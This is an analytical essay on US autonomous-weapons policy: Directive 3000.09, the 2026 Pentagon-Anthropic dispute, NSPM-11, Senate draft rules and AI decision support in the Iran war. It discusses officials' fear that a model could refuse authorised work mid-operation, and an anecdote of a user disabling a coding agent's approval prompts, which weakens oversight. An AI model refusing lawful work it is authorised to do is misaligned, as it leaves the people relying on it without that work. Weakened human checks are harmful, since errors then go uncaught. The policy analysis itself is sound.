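The main strength of the directive's approach is its durability. Its basic definition has hardly changed since 2012, when, by Scharre's account, the deep learning revolution began. EU lawmakers, by contrast, rewrote their definition of AI several times in three years. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes an official who expected that some future autonomous weapons would not use AI. A definition based on machine learning would have excluded the Harpy for thirty years.

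*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* disputes that the definition stayed the same, because the revision replaced "human operator" with "operator". As autonomous technology develops, an operator might be a machine. The directive's glossary seems to rule this out by defining an operator as a person, but a later revision could change that entry without changing the main definition.

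The directive itself separates autonomy from AI more carefully than most laws do, and the people who merged them were mostly its readers. Its weakness is that software can cause a wrongful death at points other than choosing the target. A semi-autonomous missile with a learned seeker needs no senior review, yet it might lose sight of the tank its operator selected and lock on to a bus. Ordinary testing might catch that fault.

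It is harder to test whether an operator really makes the decision when a tool proposes the target. If an officer has ten seconds and no independent information, approving the tool's choice may be little more than a formality, as it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The officer has still officially selected the target, so the weapon that carries out the attack counts as semi-autonomous and does not need the senior reviews.

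## The 2026 US dispute over general-purpose AI in weapons

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether the military could use Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about a possible future use. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that Claude or any other frontier model was in use in an autonomous weapon. The military was already using Claude to analyse intelligence and help plan operations, and neither side objected to that.

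### What each side meant by the term

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's contract excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" wording to all its AI contracts within 180 days, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

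In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that choose and attack their own targets, with humans "out of the loop entirely". He thought they might prove critical for national defence, but objected that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper guardrails don't exist yet. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it did not accept.

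Others described the same limit differently. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) referred to developing weapons that fire "with no human involvement", and Senator Markey's office referred to weapons that can engage targets without "meaningful human decision-making". A Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which picks its own targets after a sailor has switched it on, could fit one version but not another. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means, but he otherwise finds Anthropic's position reasonable.

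The Pentagon also gave more than one account of what it wanted. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it only wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports two of his examples: responding to a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds, and using a laser to shoot down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years and didn't want to negotiate each one. Anthropic disputes parts of his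 account.

Michael's examples are good arguments for automatic defences but weaker ones for putting Claude in them. The Phalanx already works automatically without a large language model, and Anthropic's limit applied only to its own product. Horowitz adds that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link after launch, so a model that runs only in a distant data centre can't control one. He also doubts that a language model would pass the Pentagon's weapons review.

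Pentagon officials made a better argument when they said that grey areas would make Anthropic's terms unworkable. For example, if an engineer asks Claude to correct a few lines of code for the laser's automatic mode, it is hard to say whether Claude has helped to develop an autonomous weapon.

### From an ultimatum to two courts

According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that if Anthropic didn't give way, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs. Amodei pointed out that the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

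The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, with up to six months to phase Claude out. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the United States and Israel began bombing Iran hours later with the help of Anthropic's tools. In March the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI had announced its own deal by then, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* reports agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks by May.

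Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was illegal (Washington Examiner, *Federal judge rules War Department’s designation of Anthropic*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other, so the Pentagon can continue removing Claude (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing.

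By September the argument was more about whether Anthropic was a reliable supplier than whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work. Michael had described a similar fear to Fortune (2026), that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the middle of a fight. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems shouldn't keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

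The two sides were worried about different failures, both of them real. A model that refuses to help can leave soldiers exposed, and a model that misreads an image can get bystanders killed. A contract for "any lawful use" settles who decides what to ask of Claude, but it doesn't by itself make either failure less likely.

### Ninety days to update the directive

On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year.

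These rules directly address Michael's fear. They could also delay repairs, because the supplier of a faulty military model would need approval before fixing it, while OpenAI needed no one's permission to restore the older GPT-4o. But the approval step could also prevent an untested update from arriving during an operation, so the rules may still be worth the delay.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It doesn't specify which of the directive's definitions or reviews should change. The update has to fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment while keeping AI reliable and controllable, and those aims will sometimes conflict.

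No revised directive was public by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one without publishing it, so nobody outside the government can tell whether one exists or what it changes. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so some members may find out before the public does.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the deadline in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that rushed changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Patriot shootings of 2003 show that friendly fire doesn't depend on advanced AI. Gallego also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths on an ally's territory. The ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces,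 which could hurt the United States far more than the weapon's direct damage.

Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. He wanted answers by 26 June. The following week he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing yet (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

A defence official told the same outlet that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible, but the department was repeating the best-known myth about its policy at a time when it had to rewrite that policy.

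### The Senate committee's rules

Congress could set rules that a defence secretary can't change alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. As Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also put the directive's review process into law, along with its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". To make that phrase more specific, the committee listed what systems must have:

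- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of target
- compliance with the law of armed conflict, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Under the draft bill, the Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the most useful parts of the bill, because near misses are much more common than disasters. Staff at the nuclear warning posts learned to recognise harmless readings by seeing thousands of them. But the bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds.

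The draft bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Such a ban would not have covered the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the computers involved only informed the people who decided. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that provision out of the draft.

Most of the committee's text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The text also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced their own proposals. The Reed–Coons version is less specific about protection from domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. In mid-June the defence bill had not reached the Senate floor, and by the summer these rules were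 still a committee recommendation.

The committee also wanted a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

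### Software that works before the weapon does

The dispute with Anthropic was about weapons that choose targets, but work a model does long before a weapon is launched can also affect who dies. In what the military calls decision support, a model can sort intercepted messages, mark buildings on satellite images, rank targets or suggest which aircraft to send.

Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran (NOTUS). The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and says people made the final decisions (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Early in the war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because their data was outdated.

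That strike is weak evidence against AI in particular. The reports do not establish that a model picked the school, and a clerk with an old map could have made the same mistake. AI may change how many targets people have to check in a day. A thousand attacks in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 63 people working one eight-hour shift each could spend half an hour on every target. The speed of the campaign therefore doesn't show that human approval was a formality. Outsiders would need to know how many people checked the targets, what information they had and how often they rejected one.

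Those checks matter more as the list grows. In a hypothetical case, a tool proposes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong. If the reviewers catch eight of the ten, two mistaken attacks go ahead. If long practice with a mostly accurate tool has made them careless and they catch only two, eight go ahead, although the software is no worse. In a similar case on a small scale, Schneider says he got tired of approving each action of Claude's coding agent and looked up how to turn the requests off. He has had no trouble since, which is the kind of experience that would make someone stop checking.

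Just Security argues that the war in Iran shows AI already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires. In future, a weapon may be one part of a network, and most of the autonomy may lie elsewhere in that network. The directive's definitions would then focus on the wrong part of the system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes a similar argument about software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. The closest American system, Maven Smart System, is mainly a tool for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon made it a formal programme with its own budget line in March 2026.

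### Which systems the proposals would reach

Three systems are useful for testing these proposals. In the first, a general-purpose model at a headquarters proposes targets and an officer approves each one. The second is a Phalanx-type gun that runs conventional software. A sailor has switched it to automatic mode and can stop it.

The third is a hypothetical drone swarm that chooses its own targets, has no radio link and learns during the mission. If one drone hits an army truck and the others learn to look for its colour, they may all attack the next farm vehicle of that colour. The table gives a rough reading of each proposal.

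| | Model that proposes targets | Phalanx-type gun | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contract limit | No, because a person decides | No, unless it used Claude | Yes, if it used Claude |
| 2023 directive | Usually not, if it is separate from the weapon | Yes, but without senior review on a crewed ship | Yes, with senior review |
| NSPM-11's rules on control | Yes | Only if its software counts as AI | Yes |
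| Senate committee's draft | Partly | Probably, and it could comply easily | Yes, but it might be unable to comply |
| CSIS's definition | Not while a person approves each target | Yes | Yes |

The gun poses little difficulty because every proposal either leaves it alone or calls for things it already has. The swarm is harder because NSPM-11 defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, and nobody can do either during a mission without a link. The Senate draft's requirements for supervision and intervention raise the same problem. Read strictly, they might also rule out simpler weapons that nobody can call back after launch, which seems odd in a bill meant to promote more autonomous weapons. A built-in time limit might count as a way to end the swarm's attack, but it would not let anyone supervise the attack.

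Of the three, only the model that proposes targets is already in heavy use, and the proposals cover it least. NSPM-11 would require it to be reliable and controllable but sets no standard for approving a target. The Senate draft comes closer to setting one, since it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The records it would require of how a system chose a target would help investigators if the requirement also covered headquarters software.

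CSIS's explanation of its proposal covers any software agent whose actions can lead to a death, but its definition covers only agents that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The headquarters model would fall outside the definition if a human had to approve its action with even one click. CSIS mainly has in mind future software that will act without such approval, and it wants the military to adopt that software faster.

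### Whether one standard of responsibility is enough

Horowitz thinks people worry too much about the weapon. American policy and the law of war require a human to be responsible for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous drone. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, and advice from an AI tool doesn't excuse them. This standard has an advantage over a list of technologies because it doesn't go out of date and nobody can avoid it by moving a function from the missile to a computer at headquarters.

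Schneider objects that such rules offer little protection if a defence secretary ignores them. Horowitz replies that this would be a reason not to work with the Pentagon at all, and has nothing to do with autonomy. Horowitz is mostly right, but soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and replacing them with software removes that check unless the software is built to refuse. Michael was worried about that kind of built-in refusal.

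The case for treating decision support separately is that an officer can be fully accountable for approving a target and still have no way to tell that the model relied on an old photograph. Punishing the officer afterwards would not fix the model or help the next officer. Using one phrase for the Phalanx, the swarm and the headquarters model makes this problem easy to miss, because the phrase draws attention to whether a person approved the shot, which is always the case at headquarters.

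Horowitz shares this concern. He told Schneider that he worries less about rogue drone swarms than about senior leaders who don't understand AI and trust its recommendations too much. The training and procedures that apply to soldiers in the field don't necessarily apply to those leaders. The two views therefore differ mainly on the remedy. Directive 3000.09 probably shouldn't cover every planning tool, because its senior reviews suit a missile better than software that changes every few weeks. But a general duty of human responsibility is too vague to show whether anyone is checking the AI's recommendations.

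Diplomacy has the same problem. In November, Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, and an officer could meet the requirement as reported by approving a list without reading it.

The Pentagon could measure the quality of that involvement. In exercises, testers could add known mistakes to the model's proposals, such as a building still listed as a barracks two years after it became a school, and measure the share that officers catch at 50 targets a day and at 1,000. If the share falls sharply as the number of targets rises, the military would need more reviewers or fewer targets, whichever model it used. Senior commanders should take the same test.
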